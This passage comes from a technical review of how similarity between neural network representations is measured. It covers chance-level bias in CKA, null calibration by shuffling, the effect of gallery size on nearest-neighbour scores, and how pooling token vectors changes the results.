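They then compared two image classifiers with fMRI and MEG recordings from people looking at photographs. fMRI tracks blood flow in the brain, and MEG measures the brain's magnetic fields. Ordinary CKA rose through the layers of both networks. It rose almost as much when they shuffled the images in the brain data, so that a network's response to one photograph was paired with the brain's response to another. The correct order scored slightly higher than the shuffled one for fMRI and no higher for MEG. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data and slightly positive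 for the correctly ordered fMRI data, but it showed no alignment for MEG. Without the shuffled control, the rising curves would have looked like evidence that deeper layers resemble the brain more.

### When the units are a sample too

Brain recordings cover only a few of the neurons in a region, and Chun and colleagues show that debiased CKA is then too *low*. The two terms under its square root compare each model or brain region with itself, so every recorded neuron gets paired with itself, just as every input does in ordinary CKA. This inflates the denominator. If $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the effective dimensions of the full populations and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the numbers of neurons sampled, the average debiased score is approximately

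$$\frac{\mathrm{CKA}}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{D_1-1}{d_1}\right)\left(1+\frac{D_2-1}{d_2}\right)}}$$

With an effective dimension of 300 and 200 sampled neurons on each side, two perfectly aligned populations score 0.40. Chun and colleagues correct this by also leaving out the pairs that match a neuron with itself. They tested their estimator on two separate groups of electrodes in the same region of a monkey's brain, where the true score should be 1. It came close to 1 even with few electrodes, while ordinary and debiased CKA scored far below 1. Between two monkeys, their estimator gave about 0.6 for V1, an early visual area, and 0.3 for IT, a late one.

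A researcher comparing two particular networks can usually read every unit and so doesn't need this correction. It matters if narrow networks are treated as small samples of the units in a very wide network. If that full population of units has an effective dimension of 300, debiased CKA would rise from 0.46 at width 256 to 0.93 at width 4,096, even though all the networks sample the same population. Whether that rise is an error depends on the question, because the narrow networks do differ from one another.

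The choice of what to treat as a sample can reverse the direction of the bias. The random matrices with 1,000 inputs and width 4,096 score 0.80. Over all possible inputs, the two models share nothing, so the true score is 0 and 0.80 is far too high. Xiong and colleagues consider the same kind of random data but keep the inputs fixed while the number of units grows. Each model then places every input at right angles to all the others, so the two tables of dot products become identical and the true score is 1. By that standard, 0.80 is too low. The first standard applies to questions about how models represent images or text in general.

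### Shuffling the pairs

Null calibration estimates the chance level from the data instead of a formula, so it works for measures that have no debiased version. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* gives this procedure:

1. Compute the score *s* on the correctly paired matrices.
2. Shuffle the rows of one matrix, so that each input in the first model is paired with a random input in the second, and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
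3. Sort the shuffled scores together with the real one and take the threshold τ near the top. With 200 shuffles and a 5% error rate, it is the 191st of the 201 scores in ascending order.
4. For a measure with a maximum of 1, report

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

5. Report a *p*-value as well, which is one plus the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one, divided by one plus the number of shuffles.

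A perfect score stays at 1, and any score at or below the threshold becomes 0. Shuffling only reorders the entries in one model's table of dot products, so 200 shuffles for linear CKA take about 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an older graphics card.

In simulations with unrelated matrices, at most 5% of the calibrated scores were above zero, as intended. The researchers also tested pretrained vision transformers from two families on 1,024 images. Within each family, the models differed in width but not in training data or objective. The threshold rose with the combined width of the two models being compared (correlation 0.88), which is direct evidence that chance similarity increases with width in real networks.

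When both models have the same effective dimension, null calibration and debiased CKA should agree. Substituting the chance level *D*/(*n* + *D*) for τ in the calibration formula gives the true score *c*. The researchers' simulations used equal widths, and the two corrections were very close.

They come apart when the effective dimensions differ. Suppose two models have effective dimensions of 100 and 4,000, a true CKA of 0.50 and 1,000 inputs. Extending the calculation for unrelated models to this case gives these approximate scores:

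| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| True CKA | 0.50 |
| Ordinary CKA | 0.48 |
| Average score after shuffling | 0.27 |
| Null-calibrated CKA | 0.29 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.50 |

The self-pairs inflate the numerator here, but they inflate the product of the two norms in the denominator slightly more, so ordinary CKA ends up a little too low. Calibration then subtracts a chance level from a score that is already too low. Xiong and colleagues object more generally that an empirical zero point can expose overconfident claims of similarity but does not correct sampling bias. The example supports their objection, because shuffling estimates the score expected when there is no similarity but does not measure the error in the score when there is some.

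Shuffling also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If a probe set contains several photographs of each object or several frames of each video, the shuffles have to preserve those groups. Shuffling only provides a comparison with models that have no relationship at all. The dog-and-car models, which agreed only on class, would keep almost all of their 0.89. Two untrained networks whose scores are high because they both preserve similarities between the raw inputs would also keep almost all of their scores.

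One of the researchers' tests shows how hard it is to define unrelated models. They passed the same random inputs through two independent random networks, some of them simple linear maps, and described the outputs as sharing no systematic structure. Ordinary CKA rose with width, while the calibrated score stayed at zero. Chun and colleagues use almost the same construction as an example of *perfect* alignment, because random linear maps with enough outputs preserve the distances between inputs. For linear maps, the calibrated score can stay at zero only if the inputs have many more dimensions than the outputs. Otherwise, both maps preserve much of the inputs' arrangement, so their outputs really are similar.

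### The best of many layer pairs

Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, as Huh and colleagues did. The highest of many noisy scores is above their average, even if none reflects a real similarity. Two ten-layer models give 100 pairs of layers, while a 25-layer and a 40-layer model give 1,000. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the expected maximum would be 2.5 standard deviations above the average for 100 pairs and 3.2 for 1,000. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real increase is smaller, but deeper models still have more chances of a high score.

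*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrects for this by calibrating the highest score across all pairs of layers. Each shuffle applies the same reordering to all layers of the second model, computes the score for every pair of layers and keeps the highest. These maxima set the threshold. In simulations, calibrating each pair separately and then taking the highest result still gave higher scores to deeper models.

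This second inflation is probably much smaller than the first when all the layers have the same chance level. For unrelated Gaussian representations and 1,000 inputs, shuffled CKA scores have a standard deviation of only about 0.001, so the best of 1,000 pairs would exceed the average by less than 0.01. The search is a bigger problem when chance levels differ between layers, because the maximum then tends to come from layers with a high effective dimension. Shuffled scores could also vary more when a few inputs have extreme representations.

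### The convergence trend after calibration

The researchers applied both corrections to Huh and colleagues' main experiment, using the same 1,024 image–caption pairs and 204 combinations of a language model and a vision model. The models' widths ranged from about a fifth of the number of inputs to eight times that number. For each measure, the researchers correlated the highest score over all layer pairs with the language model's ability.

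| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (12 language and 4 vision models) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual kNN, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual kNN, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend weakened considerably for the global measures but hardly changed for mutual kNN, whose chance level depends on *k* and the number of inputs but not on width. Comparisons between language models and video models showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that models converge on which inputs are near one another but not on the overall arrangement, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. A version of CKA restricted to very close inputs showed no alignment after calibration, so they add that the convergence covers which inputs are neighbours but not how far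 apart they are.

The similarity itself remained after calibration, with all 204 combinations scoring significantly above chance on both global and local measures. Calibration largely removed the increase in similarity with ability, although a correlation of 0.45 remained for linear CKA.

The results for debiased CKA are harder to explain. Its chance level is about zero at every width, so width inflation can't account for its initial correlation of 0.65. The search over layers may explain it, but the search should have only a tiny effect for well-behaved representations. The calibration may also have removed a real trend. If larger language models have higher effective dimensions while the vision model stays the same, the gap in effective dimension widens, and calibration lowers the scores of the largest models most. Computing debiased CKA on 100,000 image–caption pairs, at layers chosen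 in advance, would avoid both problems.

The rise in ordinary CKA with 1,024 inputs was therefore a poor basis for claiming global convergence. The evidence gives weaker support to the claim that there is no global convergence. The finding for near neighbours is more secure because it remains almost unchanged.

### Whether width makes models more alike

Bangachev and colleagues suggest that wider models may score higher because they really are more similar. In their account, an input has a small number of attributes, and a model represents each attribute as a direction. The dot product between two inputs' representations combines contributions from the attributes the inputs share, accidental overlap between the directions of different attributes, and estimation error. A wider model has more room to keep its directions apart. With less overlap, its dot products depend more on the shared attributes,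 which are the same for every model.

To test this, Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 30 models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each representation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned collection, here 128 out of 16,384. The directions overlapped less in wider models, but the raw representations were no closer to perpendicular. Bangachev and colleagues take this as evidence against the random-matrix explanation, under which the raw representations should become closer to perpendicular as width increases.

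Their objection is reasonable, because the chance level rises only if the effective dimension rises, and the vectors get no closer to perpendicular as width grows, which suggests that it doesn't. But the shuffled scores for the two families of vision transformers did rise with width, even though shuffling destroys any agreement about shared attributes. An offset common to all vectors could explain both results, because it would keep raw dot products large at any width, whereas CKA removes it by centring.

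The two effects may occur together. Adding inputs would distinguish them, because inflation from self-pairs shrinks as the probe set grows, while a real increase in similarity remains.

### A distance that can be estimated without bias

Even debiased CKA still has some bias. Its numerator is correct on average, and so are the two terms under the square root when every unit is included, but the ratio computed from them is not. When there are repeated samples, Chun and colleagues suggest partly correcting this by averaging the numerators and the terms in the denominator over the samples before dividing.

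The proof by Xiong and colleagues that CKA has no unbiased estimator uses two populations of units. The units of one all respond in the same way, while those of the other respond in that way with probability *p* and in an unrelated way otherwise. The true CKA is

$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}}$$

The expected value of any estimator based on a fixed number of sampled units is a polynomial in *p*, because the number of units of the first kind follows a binomial distribution. The true CKA is not a polynomial in *p*, so no such estimator can be unbiased across a whole range of *p*. This proof assumes that the units are sampled, so it doesn't rule out an unbiased estimator for networks whose units are all known.

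Their alternative, the squared centred kernel distance, has no ratio. With dot products averaged over units instead of summed, it is the mean squared difference between the two models' centred dot products:

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2=\mathbb{E}\big[\bar k(u,u')^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\bar h(u,u')^2\big]-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\bar k(u,u')\,\bar h(u,u')\big]$$

Each of the three terms has an unbiased estimator that skips repeated inputs and, where necessary, repeated units. For *n* inputs and $d_1$ and $d_2$ sampled units, the variance of the estimate is at most a constant times

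$$\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2,\qquad \varepsilon=\frac1n+\frac1{d_1}+\frac1{d_2}$$

This rate doesn't depend on the complexity of the inputs, so natural photographs require no more samples than simple patterns if the activations stay within similar bounds. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units from each system, ε is 0.003. Using ten times as many inputs reduces it only to 0.0021, so Xiong and colleagues advise experimenters to keep the numbers of inputs and recorded units about equal. Their advice is for using recordings to estimate their distance measure, but ordinary CKA can give unrelated networks a score of 0.5 when the numbers of inputs and dimensions are equal.

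The drawback of the distance is that it changes when a model's activations are multiplied by a constant, which CKA was designed not to do. Xiong and colleagues do not claim that the distance is a better measure in general. In their comparison of four networks and six sets of monkey recordings, small samples reproduced the ranking of pairs more accurately with the distance than with CKA.

They recommend bootstrapping. The researcher repeatedly draws a new probe set of the same size from the original inputs, with replacement, and recomputes the result each time. The spread of the results estimates the sampling error. If the units are also a sample, the researcher redraws them at the same time. Bootstrapping becomes unreliable when the distance is close to zero. In that case, a shuffling test or a specialised form of bootstrap is needed.

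Bootstrapping also biases debiased measures, because drawing *n* inputs with replacement produces about *n* pairs of identical copies (counting both orders), and each acts as a self-pair. Debiased CKA excludes the diagonal but not these pairs, so nearly all of the original inflation returns. Researchers should therefore exclude pairs of copies too, or at least not use the average of the bootstrapped scores as their estimate.

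### How many inputs are enough

In the tests reported in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, a diverse set of 10,000 ImageNet images was enough for linear CKA. By the formula for the chance level, keeping that level below 0.05 takes about 19 inputs per effective dimension, so 10,000 inputs should be enough elsewhere for effective dimensions up to about 500. An effective dimension of 26 needs about 500 inputs, while a model that spread its variance evenly over 4,096 dimensions would need about 78,000.

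A simple check is to recompute the score on random halves of the probe set. If the score is clearly different on the halves, the probe set is too small. For example, if two models have an effective dimension of 500 and a true CKA of 0.50, ordinary CKA is about 0.67 with 1,000 inputs and 0.75 with 500. For the same models, it would be 0.52 with 10,000 inputs and 0.55 with 5,000.

Linear CKA is practical with large probe sets because the formula based on $Y^\top X$ needs only matrices whose size depends on the models' widths, and a program can accumulate them in batches. Versions of CKA that emphasise nearby inputs need the full matrix of pairs, which has 100 million entries for 10,000 inputs. They also tend to need more inputs, because they give most pairs of different inputs a similarity near zero, so the pairs of each input with itself make up a larger share of the total. In the extreme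 case, where every input resembles only itself, ordinary CKA is 1 for any two models.

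## Nearest-neighbour scores and the size of the gallery

Adding inputs makes linear CKA more accurate, but with mutual kNN at a fixed *k* it also changes what the score measures. Ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of a gallery of 1,024 items, but the nearest 0.00007% of a gallery of 15 million. In a web collection of that size, many of the ten will be near-duplicates of the input.

### Ten neighbours in a larger gallery

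Two hypothetical models sort items into the same 50 equally large categories but arrange the items within each category independently. In both models, an item's ten nearest neighbours all come from its own category, so the overlap is the same as if they were picked at random from that category. In a gallery of 1,000, each item has 19 others in its category, and the score is 10/19, or 0.53. In a gallery of a million, each item has 19,999 others in its category, and the score is 0.0005.

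| Gallery | Score, *k* = 10 | Chance level, *k* = 10 | Corrected for chance | Score, *k* = *n*/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | 0.50 |

The models agree on the categories, and on nothing else, in every row.

The chance level in the table is *k*/(*n* − 1), which *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves for unrelated models. Each item has *n* − 1 possible neighbours, and the second model's list contains *k* of them, independent of the first model's list, so each neighbour in the first list has probability *k*/(*n* − 1) of also being in the second. The corrected scores use the null-calibration formula with this chance level as the threshold.

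This correction matters for small galleries. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a group of scientific datasets with between 123 and 10,000 paired samples, where the chance level at *k* = 10 ranges from about 0.08 to 0.001. But the correction cannot remove the fall in scores shown in the table, because the chance level is only a small part of each score. Most of the fall occurs because the nearest neighbours get closer as the gallery grows, until the models no longer agree on which items are nearest.

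### From 1,024 items to 15 million

Koepke and colleagues measured this drop in real models. They scored the same 1,024 Wikipedia items as Huh and colleagues, but searched for neighbours in larger galleries, first a million image–caption pairs from Wikipedia and then 15 million from LAION, a collection of web images. They removed duplicates before searching. Only the available neighbours changed.

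For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, the nearest-neighbour score at *k* = 10 fell from 0.135 with the original gallery to 0.008 with 15 million items. At *k* = 1 it fell from 0.058 to 0.001, which is about one shared nearest neighbour among all 1,024 inputs. When *k* was set to 1% of the gallery size, the score stayed stable.

As the gallery grew from 1,024 to a million items, the average cosine similarity between an input and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91 in DINOv2 and from 0.50 to 0.76 in OpenLLaMA. In a small gallery, two models may both match an input to the same loosely related item because there is nothing closer. In a large one, the vision model might match a photograph of a car to one of another car in the same pose, while the language model matches the photograph's caption to one about the same make of car. Both matches are reasonable, but they count as a disagreement.

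After correction for chance, the score still falls from 0.126 to 0.008. Dividing the uncorrected score by chance instead gives a ratio that rises, since 0.135 is about 14 times the chance level and 0.008 is about 12,000 times it. (Koepke and colleagues put the second ratio at about 800, which would fit a gallery of one million.) They reject the ratio as a measure of convergence, because identical representations would share all their neighbours at every gallery size. The ratio is still informative, because in the invented example it stays near 50, the number of categories. Its rise for the real models therefore means that they agree on something finer than a fixed set of categories. Much of this agreement may be trivial, however, as most of the matches that Koepke and colleagues found in the two largest galleries were near-duplicates that their filter had missed.

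The scores still fell as the gallery grew when Koepke and colleagues used larger versions of both models, tried two other vision models and two other language models, or chose the best pair of layers again for each gallery. Replacing the Wikipedia captions with detailed descriptions of about 500 words raised the scores but did not stop them falling. Video–text and audio–text pairs showed the same pattern in galleries of up to 100,000 items.

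The larger gallery also affected the main evidence for convergence, which is that stronger language models share more neighbours with vision models. With a million items and *k* = 10, this trend disappeared. It returned when Koepke and colleagues raised *k* to 10,000, again the nearest 1%. Part of the disappearance may be due to scale, because shrinking every model's score by the same factor also shrinks the gaps between them. With 1,024 items, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* found that the trend was clearest at *k* = 10 and flattened for the larger models at *k* = 100, the nearest 10%. The trend is therefore best established for neighbourhoods of about 1% of the gallery, and weaker for broader or much narrower ones.

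Even at 1%, the rise may be levelling off. Koepke and colleagues fitted a straight line to the 19 language models from the original study and used it to predict the scores of 36 newer ones. When they measured ability by science questions, arithmetic, general knowledge or logic, the line predicted worse than the newer models' average score. It did better for text prediction and common-sense completion, where it explained 49% and 30% of the variation. They kept the vision model fixed in each comparison, which could limit the scores, but the levelling off appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2.

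### Several captions for one image

A gallery can also become denser because one item has several counterparts. Koepke and colleagues tested this with a dataset that has 12 generated images for each text prompt and 11 generated captions for each real image. They started with one image per prompt and added the others step by step, then did the same with captions.

| Measure | Adding images per prompt | Adding captions per image |
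|---|---|---|
| Mutual kNN, *k* = 10 | 0.119 → 0.012 | 0.110 → 0.008 |
| Linear CKA | between 0.63 and 0.66 | between 0.47 and 0.50 |
| RSA | between 0.56 and 0.59 | between 0.37 and 0.40 |

Mutual kNN falls because of how it counts matches. With 12 images per prompt, each image has 11 siblings made from the same text. If a vision model places these siblings closest, they fill all ten places in the image's list of nearest neighbours. The language model has only one copy of the prompt, which cannot be its own neighbour, so its list contains only other prompts. The overlap is then 0, however similarly the two models arrange the prompts.

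Setting *k* to a hundredth of the gallery did not prevent the fall here. One variant remained stable. It fixes a similarity threshold for each input, counts everything within it as a neighbour, and merges siblings into one item before comparing the lists. Koepke and colleagues found a similar fall in real Wikipedia data, using captions with five different images and images with five different captions. They treat these results as a limitation of the measure, not as evidence that the models disagree.

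### Whether a fixed number of neighbours is too strict

Koepke and colleagues argue that two models with the same representation of the world must agree at every scale, so the loss of agreement among close neighbours is evidence against convergence. By this argument, even the "local" agreement reported in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* is coarse, because it covers the nearest 1% of about a thousand varied items.

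Shi and colleagues object that a fixed *k* compares models over shorter distances as the gallery grows, so at least part of the fall comes from changing the test. Their explanation starts with a boundary around each input, at the distance of its *k*-th neighbour in the first model. The overlap falls when the second model moves inputs across that boundary. If ρ is the distance to the boundary, σ(ρ) is the typical disagreement between the models about distances of that length, and *q* is the number of independent ways in which the inputs vary, then approximately

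$$1-m_{\mathrm{NN}}\approx\frac{q}{2}\cdot\frac{\sigma(\rho)}{\rho},\qquad \rho\propto\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{1/q}$$

The gallery size and the number of neighbours affect the approximate score only through *k*/*n*. Adding items at a fixed *k* shrinks ρ, and the effect on the score depends on how fast the disagreement, σ, shrinks with it. If σ shrinks faster than ρ, the score rises towards 1. If they shrink at the same rate, it settles between 0 and 1. If σ shrinks more slowly, the score falls, eventually to 0. Shi and colleagues conjecture these three outcomes. The approximation holds only when few neighbours change, so it cannot predict scores as low as 0.1.

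They measured scores on nested sets of 256 to 16,384 images from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. The median score for vision–language pairs at *k* = 10 fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the gallery grew. The slopes below are for the logarithm of the score plotted against the logarithm of the gallery size.

| Pairs of models | Median slope | Share of the score left after 64-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
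| Copies of one language model trained from different seeds | −0.01 | 96% |
| Two vision models | −0.21 | 42% |
| A vision model and a language model | −0.57 | 9% |
| Unrelated models | −1.00 | 2% |

When *k*/*n* was the same, median scores for *k* = 10 and *k* = 100 differed by at most 4%, so researchers can roughly compare scores from galleries of different sizes if they keep *k*/*n* fixed. Scores for *k* = 1 differed by up to 19%. Shi and colleagues also planned to predict the overlap from their theory, but none of their prediction methods passed a preliminary check, so the measurements are consistent with the theory but are only a weak test of it.

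In tests by Koepke and colleagues with a fixed *k*, pairs of language models and pairs of vision models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 as the gallery grew. At *k* = 1, their scores at most halved over a range in which the vision–language score fell about 50-fold. The larger gallery therefore does not by itself explain the vision–language drop, which is good evidence that vision–language pairs share far fewer close neighbours than pairs within one modality do.

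The comparison doesn't show why scores fall between vision and language models but stay stable within one modality. Two vision models receive the same pixels, and two language models the same words, so they can agree on near-duplicates by preserving details of the raw input. A photograph and its caption contain different details. If a caption doesn't mention a car's pose, a language model cannot place that caption near captions of cars in the same pose, whatever the model has learned about cars. Better captions should therefore help, and they did raise the scores, but not enough to stop the fall. Running the same test on untrained networks would show how much of the stability within one modality comes from the shared input.

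A strict test is fair for the hypothesis that models are approaching one representation, since that implies agreement at every scale. It is poorly suited to testing whether agreement at a given scale rises with ability, because that requires holding *k*/*n* constant. The slope of −0.57 counts against explaining the collapse as agreement on categories alone, which would give a slope of −1 once fixed categories contain many more than *k* items, as in the invented example. Vision and language models evidently share some structure below the level of broad categories, but less of it at each finer scale.

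### Agreement within and between ImageNet classes

Koepke and colleagues examined the finer structure using ImageNet's validation images with generated captions of different lengths. They computed RSA over all images, over class averages (between-class), and separately inside each class (within-class). Pairs of vision models provided a ceiling, the score to expect from two good models given the same images. They null-calibrated all three RSA scores and CKA.

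| Measure | Vision–language score as a share of the vision ceiling |
|---|---|
| CKA | 83–92% |
| Between-class RSA | 84% (0.79 against 0.94 for the least similar vision pair) |
| Within-class RSA | 77–85% |
| RSA over all images | 51–58% |

Lengthening the captions raised agreement only until they reached 100 to 250 words. Language models agreed closely with one another at every caption length, with within-class scores of 0.94 to 0.98, so they represented the details of the captions consistently.

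The within-class result fits poorly with Koepke and colleagues' conclusion that the two modalities share coarse structure but not fine structure. If the modalities agreed only on categories, within-class RSA should be furthest from its ceiling, yet it comes about as close as between-class RSA. The largest gap is in RSA over all images, which mostly compares images from different classes. Possibly, details such as background affect how far a particular dog is from a particular car, and the two modalities weight these details differently. Averaging over a class removes such details. The shares of the ceiling call for some caution, because a low ceiling also produces a high share and images of one class can still differ in obvious ways.

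A further test supports the explanation based on weight. Koepke and colleagues kept only the largest principal components of one vision model and one language model and recomputed RSA over individual images. Agreement peaked at 0.75 with three components and fell to 0.55 with all of them. For pairs within one modality, agreement fell at most 0.02 from its peak, so the smaller components contain consistent information, not just noise. CKA fell by only 0.01 because the top three components carried 80% of its weight. This is why CKA looks much closer to its ceiling than RSA does.

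The mix of items in a gallery also affects agreement between vision models. Pairs of vision models scored between 0.48 and 0.68 on mutual kNN with one ImageNet image per class, and between 0.73 and 0.82 with twenty. With twenty, each image has 19 others from its class, and if each model's ten neighbours were chosen at random from those 19, the score would be 0.53 on average. A larger gallery can therefore raise the score if it contains enough obvious neighbours to fill each image's neighbour list.

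### Which inputs are near, and how near

Two models can agree on an input's ten nearest neighbours while one places them very close and the other far away. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement on neighbours separately from agreement on distances. It used the same 1,024 Wikipedia items and 204 vision–language pairs as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, with *k* = 10 and null calibration.

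They first divided all distances in each model by that model's 90th-percentile distance, to put the two on a common scale. Each shared neighbour then counted not as 1 but as

$$w_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\lvert\log d^X_{ij}-\log d^Y_{ij}\rvert}{\tau}\right)$$

where $d^X_{ij}$ and $d^Y_{ij}$ are the rescaled distances between inputs *i* and *j* in the two models. A smaller τ demands closer agreement.

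| τ | Weight when the distances differ by 10% | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% |

Some loss is inevitable, because no weight can exceed 1. More importantly, the tendency of similarity to rise with model size weakened as the score required distances to match more closely. You and colleagues tested this using rank correlations within model families, which do not weaken merely because all the scores shrink. They found the same pattern for video and text, and conclude that models converge on which inputs are related and much less on the distances between them.

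The shares in the table suggest that the distances do not differ greatly, since a typical mismatch of about 10% would produce the middle row. This is weak evidence that the models agree on distance, because if most distances within a model are similar, even unrelated pairs of inputs will have roughly matching distances after rescaling. The null calibration does not address this, because shuffling the inputs removes the shared neighbours. A more specific control would keep the shared neighbours and shuffle only their distances.

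The two models in a pair rank distances differently, so the mismatch is not just a matter of one model stretching short distances and compressing long ones. Shi and colleagues tested this on 136 vision–language pairs. If both models ranked all distances alike, an increasing curve could map one model's distances onto the other's. But after allowing for a straight-line relation between the two models' squared distances, the best increasing curve explained only about 0.1% more of the discrepancy.

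You and colleagues also claim that convergence extends beyond neighbourhoods to global structure, based on a comparison of minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs using the shortest possible total length of links. The overlap between two models' trees rose with model size, and its rank correlation with mutual kNN across the 204 pairs was 0.97. The correlation is this high because the tree overlap mostly repeats the result for *k* = 1. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of those shared by two models. The remaining links, which join separate clusters, overlapped more than expected by chance in nearly all pairs but showed no clear trend with size.

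### Neighbours before and after a fitted map

Models may also represent the same information but weight it differently, which changes the nearest neighbours. A fitted linear map can reveal this. In *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability*, Hoy, Lutterbach and colleagues (2026) applied 16 models from five families to images of the same astronomical objects from two surveys, the Legacy Survey and Hyper Suprime-Cam, which differ in depth, resolution and colour filters. They then compared each model's representations of the two sets of images.

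The procedure used 13,107 objects to fit a linear map from the first survey's representations to the second's by ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. The other 3,277 objects served as both the probe set and the gallery, so the chance level was 0.0031 at *k* = 10. Mutual kNN averaged 0.022 before the map and 0.042 after it. In all five families, it also rose faster with model size after the map, by an average of 0.007 more per tenfold increase in parameters. This difference remained when Hoy and colleagues reduced all representations to 256 dimensions, so the larger models' greater width does not explain it.

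Rotation and uniform scaling leave cosine neighbours unchanged, so the gain must come from something else the map does. Hoy and colleagues attribute it mainly to the map stretching some directions more than others. A median of 4.8% of the map's directions was enough for 90% of the gain. Larger models thus seem to contain more information that a linear map can match across surveys, while their original neighbourhoods become only slightly more alike. A low mutual kNN score therefore does not rule out using a fitted map to transfer a steering vector from one model to another.

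Even after the map is applied, two images of the same object share an average of less than 0.5 neighbours out of ten. The effect was weaker in the opposite direction, from Hyper Suprime-Cam to the Legacy Survey, and one family showed the reverse effect there. The result comes from only one astronomical dataset, and fitting the map requires thousands of correctly paired examples.

Before fitting, a single vision model's nearest neighbours for two images of the same astronomical object overlapped by only 2% in a gallery of 3,277. The overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 13.5% in a gallery of 1,024 varied Wikipedia items. Astronomical objects look much more alike than Wikipedia photographs, so a gallery of a few thousand may already be dense, and matching *k*/*n* does not make the two scores comparable. The 2% score also suggests that the high, stable scores between vision models depend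 partly on giving both models exactly the same image.

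## How token vectors are reduced to one vector

A transformer produces a vector for every token or patch, so an input's nearest neighbours depend on how those vectors are reduced to one. Most researchers choose one pooling rule and keep to it. *The Hidden States Cookbook* (2026), a study of text classification, reports that few studies compare the rules systematically.

### The common rules

Let $h_1,\dots,h_T$ be the vectors of an input's *T* tokens or patches at the chosen layer, in order.

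| Rule | Pooled vector | What survives | What disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t h_t$ | What the tokens have in common | The order of the vectors and most of what is specific to one token |
| Last token | $h_T$ | Whatever the model has gathered at the final position, usually to predict the next token | All the other vectors |
| First or class token | $h_1$ | A summary of the input, if training has taught the model to put one there | Details that the summary leaves out |
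| Maximum | Largest value over all tokens, separately for each dimension | The strongest activation in each dimension | How often it occurs and which token it comes from |
| Attention-weighted | $\sum_t\alpha_t h_t$, with weights that sum to 1 | Tokens with large weights | Tokens with small weights |
| Flattened patches | $(h_1,h_2,\dots,h_T)$, end to end | Everything, including positions | Nothing |

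Each rule builds the similarity between inputs from different pairs of tokens. Under mean pooling, the dot product between inputs *i* and *j* is

$$\bar h^{(i)}\cdot\bar h^{(j)}=\frac{1}{T_iT_j}\sum_{s,t}h^{(i)}_s\cdot h^{(j)}_t$$

The dot product of two mean-pooled vectors is the average of the dot products over every pair of tokens, one from each input. Last-token pooling uses only the pair of last tokens. Flattening sums the dot products of tokens at matching positions, so it is sensitive to where things appear. Two photographs of the same dog, one with the dog on the left and one with it on the right, can be close under mean pooling and far apart when flattened. Flattening also requires every input to have the same number of patches, and it turns an image with 256 patches of width 1,024 into a vector with 262,144 dimensions.

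### First and last positions under causal attention

Language models that generate text use causal attention, so a token's vector can depend only on that token and the ones before it. The vector at the first position therefore contains nothing about the rest of the text. If the tokeniser puts the same start marker in front of every text, the first vector is identical for all of them. Centring then turns these vectors into zeros, and linear CKA is undefined because it becomes zero divided by zero. Only the vector at the last position can depend on the whole text, whereas in encoders such as BERT the vector at every position can.

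Classification experiments also show that the first position works poorly in causal models. *POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) tested 19 pooling rules on three causal models by training linear classifiers to detect 17 properties of a passage, such as bureaucratic language. Classifiers that used the first token performed at chance. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) added a trainable class token in front of the text in the causal model Llama-3.2-3B. Classification from this token had an F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, of 0.30 on one dataset and 0 on the other, while mean and last-token pooling scored between 0.85 and 0.87. In an encoder, the first position can work well. *Distilling Formal Logic into Neural Spaces* (2026) trained an encoder to reproduce given similarities between logical formulas, and the class token, the start token and the mean all came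 close to those similarities.

Causal attention also tends to make mean pooling favour the beginning of a text. In a text of ten tokens, information about the first token can reach all ten vectors, while information about the last token is in only one.

### Three texts under five rules

This example uses three invented texts of four tokens each. The first token is a start marker with the same vector in every text. In the vectors of the other three tokens, the first dimension responds to animals and the second to vehicles.

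| Text | Start | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2, 2) | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Q | (2, 2) | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (4, 0) |
| R | (2, 2) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |

P and Q mention two animals and a vehicle in different orders, and R mentions three vehicles. The cosine similarities depend on the rule:

| Rule | P and Q | P and R |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0.63 |
| Last token | 0 | 1 |
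| First token | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum | 1 | 0.95 |
| Weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.67 |

In one model, P's nearest neighbour is Q under mean pooling and R under last-token pooling. If P's nearest neighbour in a second model is Q under both rules, the two models agree on P's nearest neighbour under mean pooling but not under last-token pooling.

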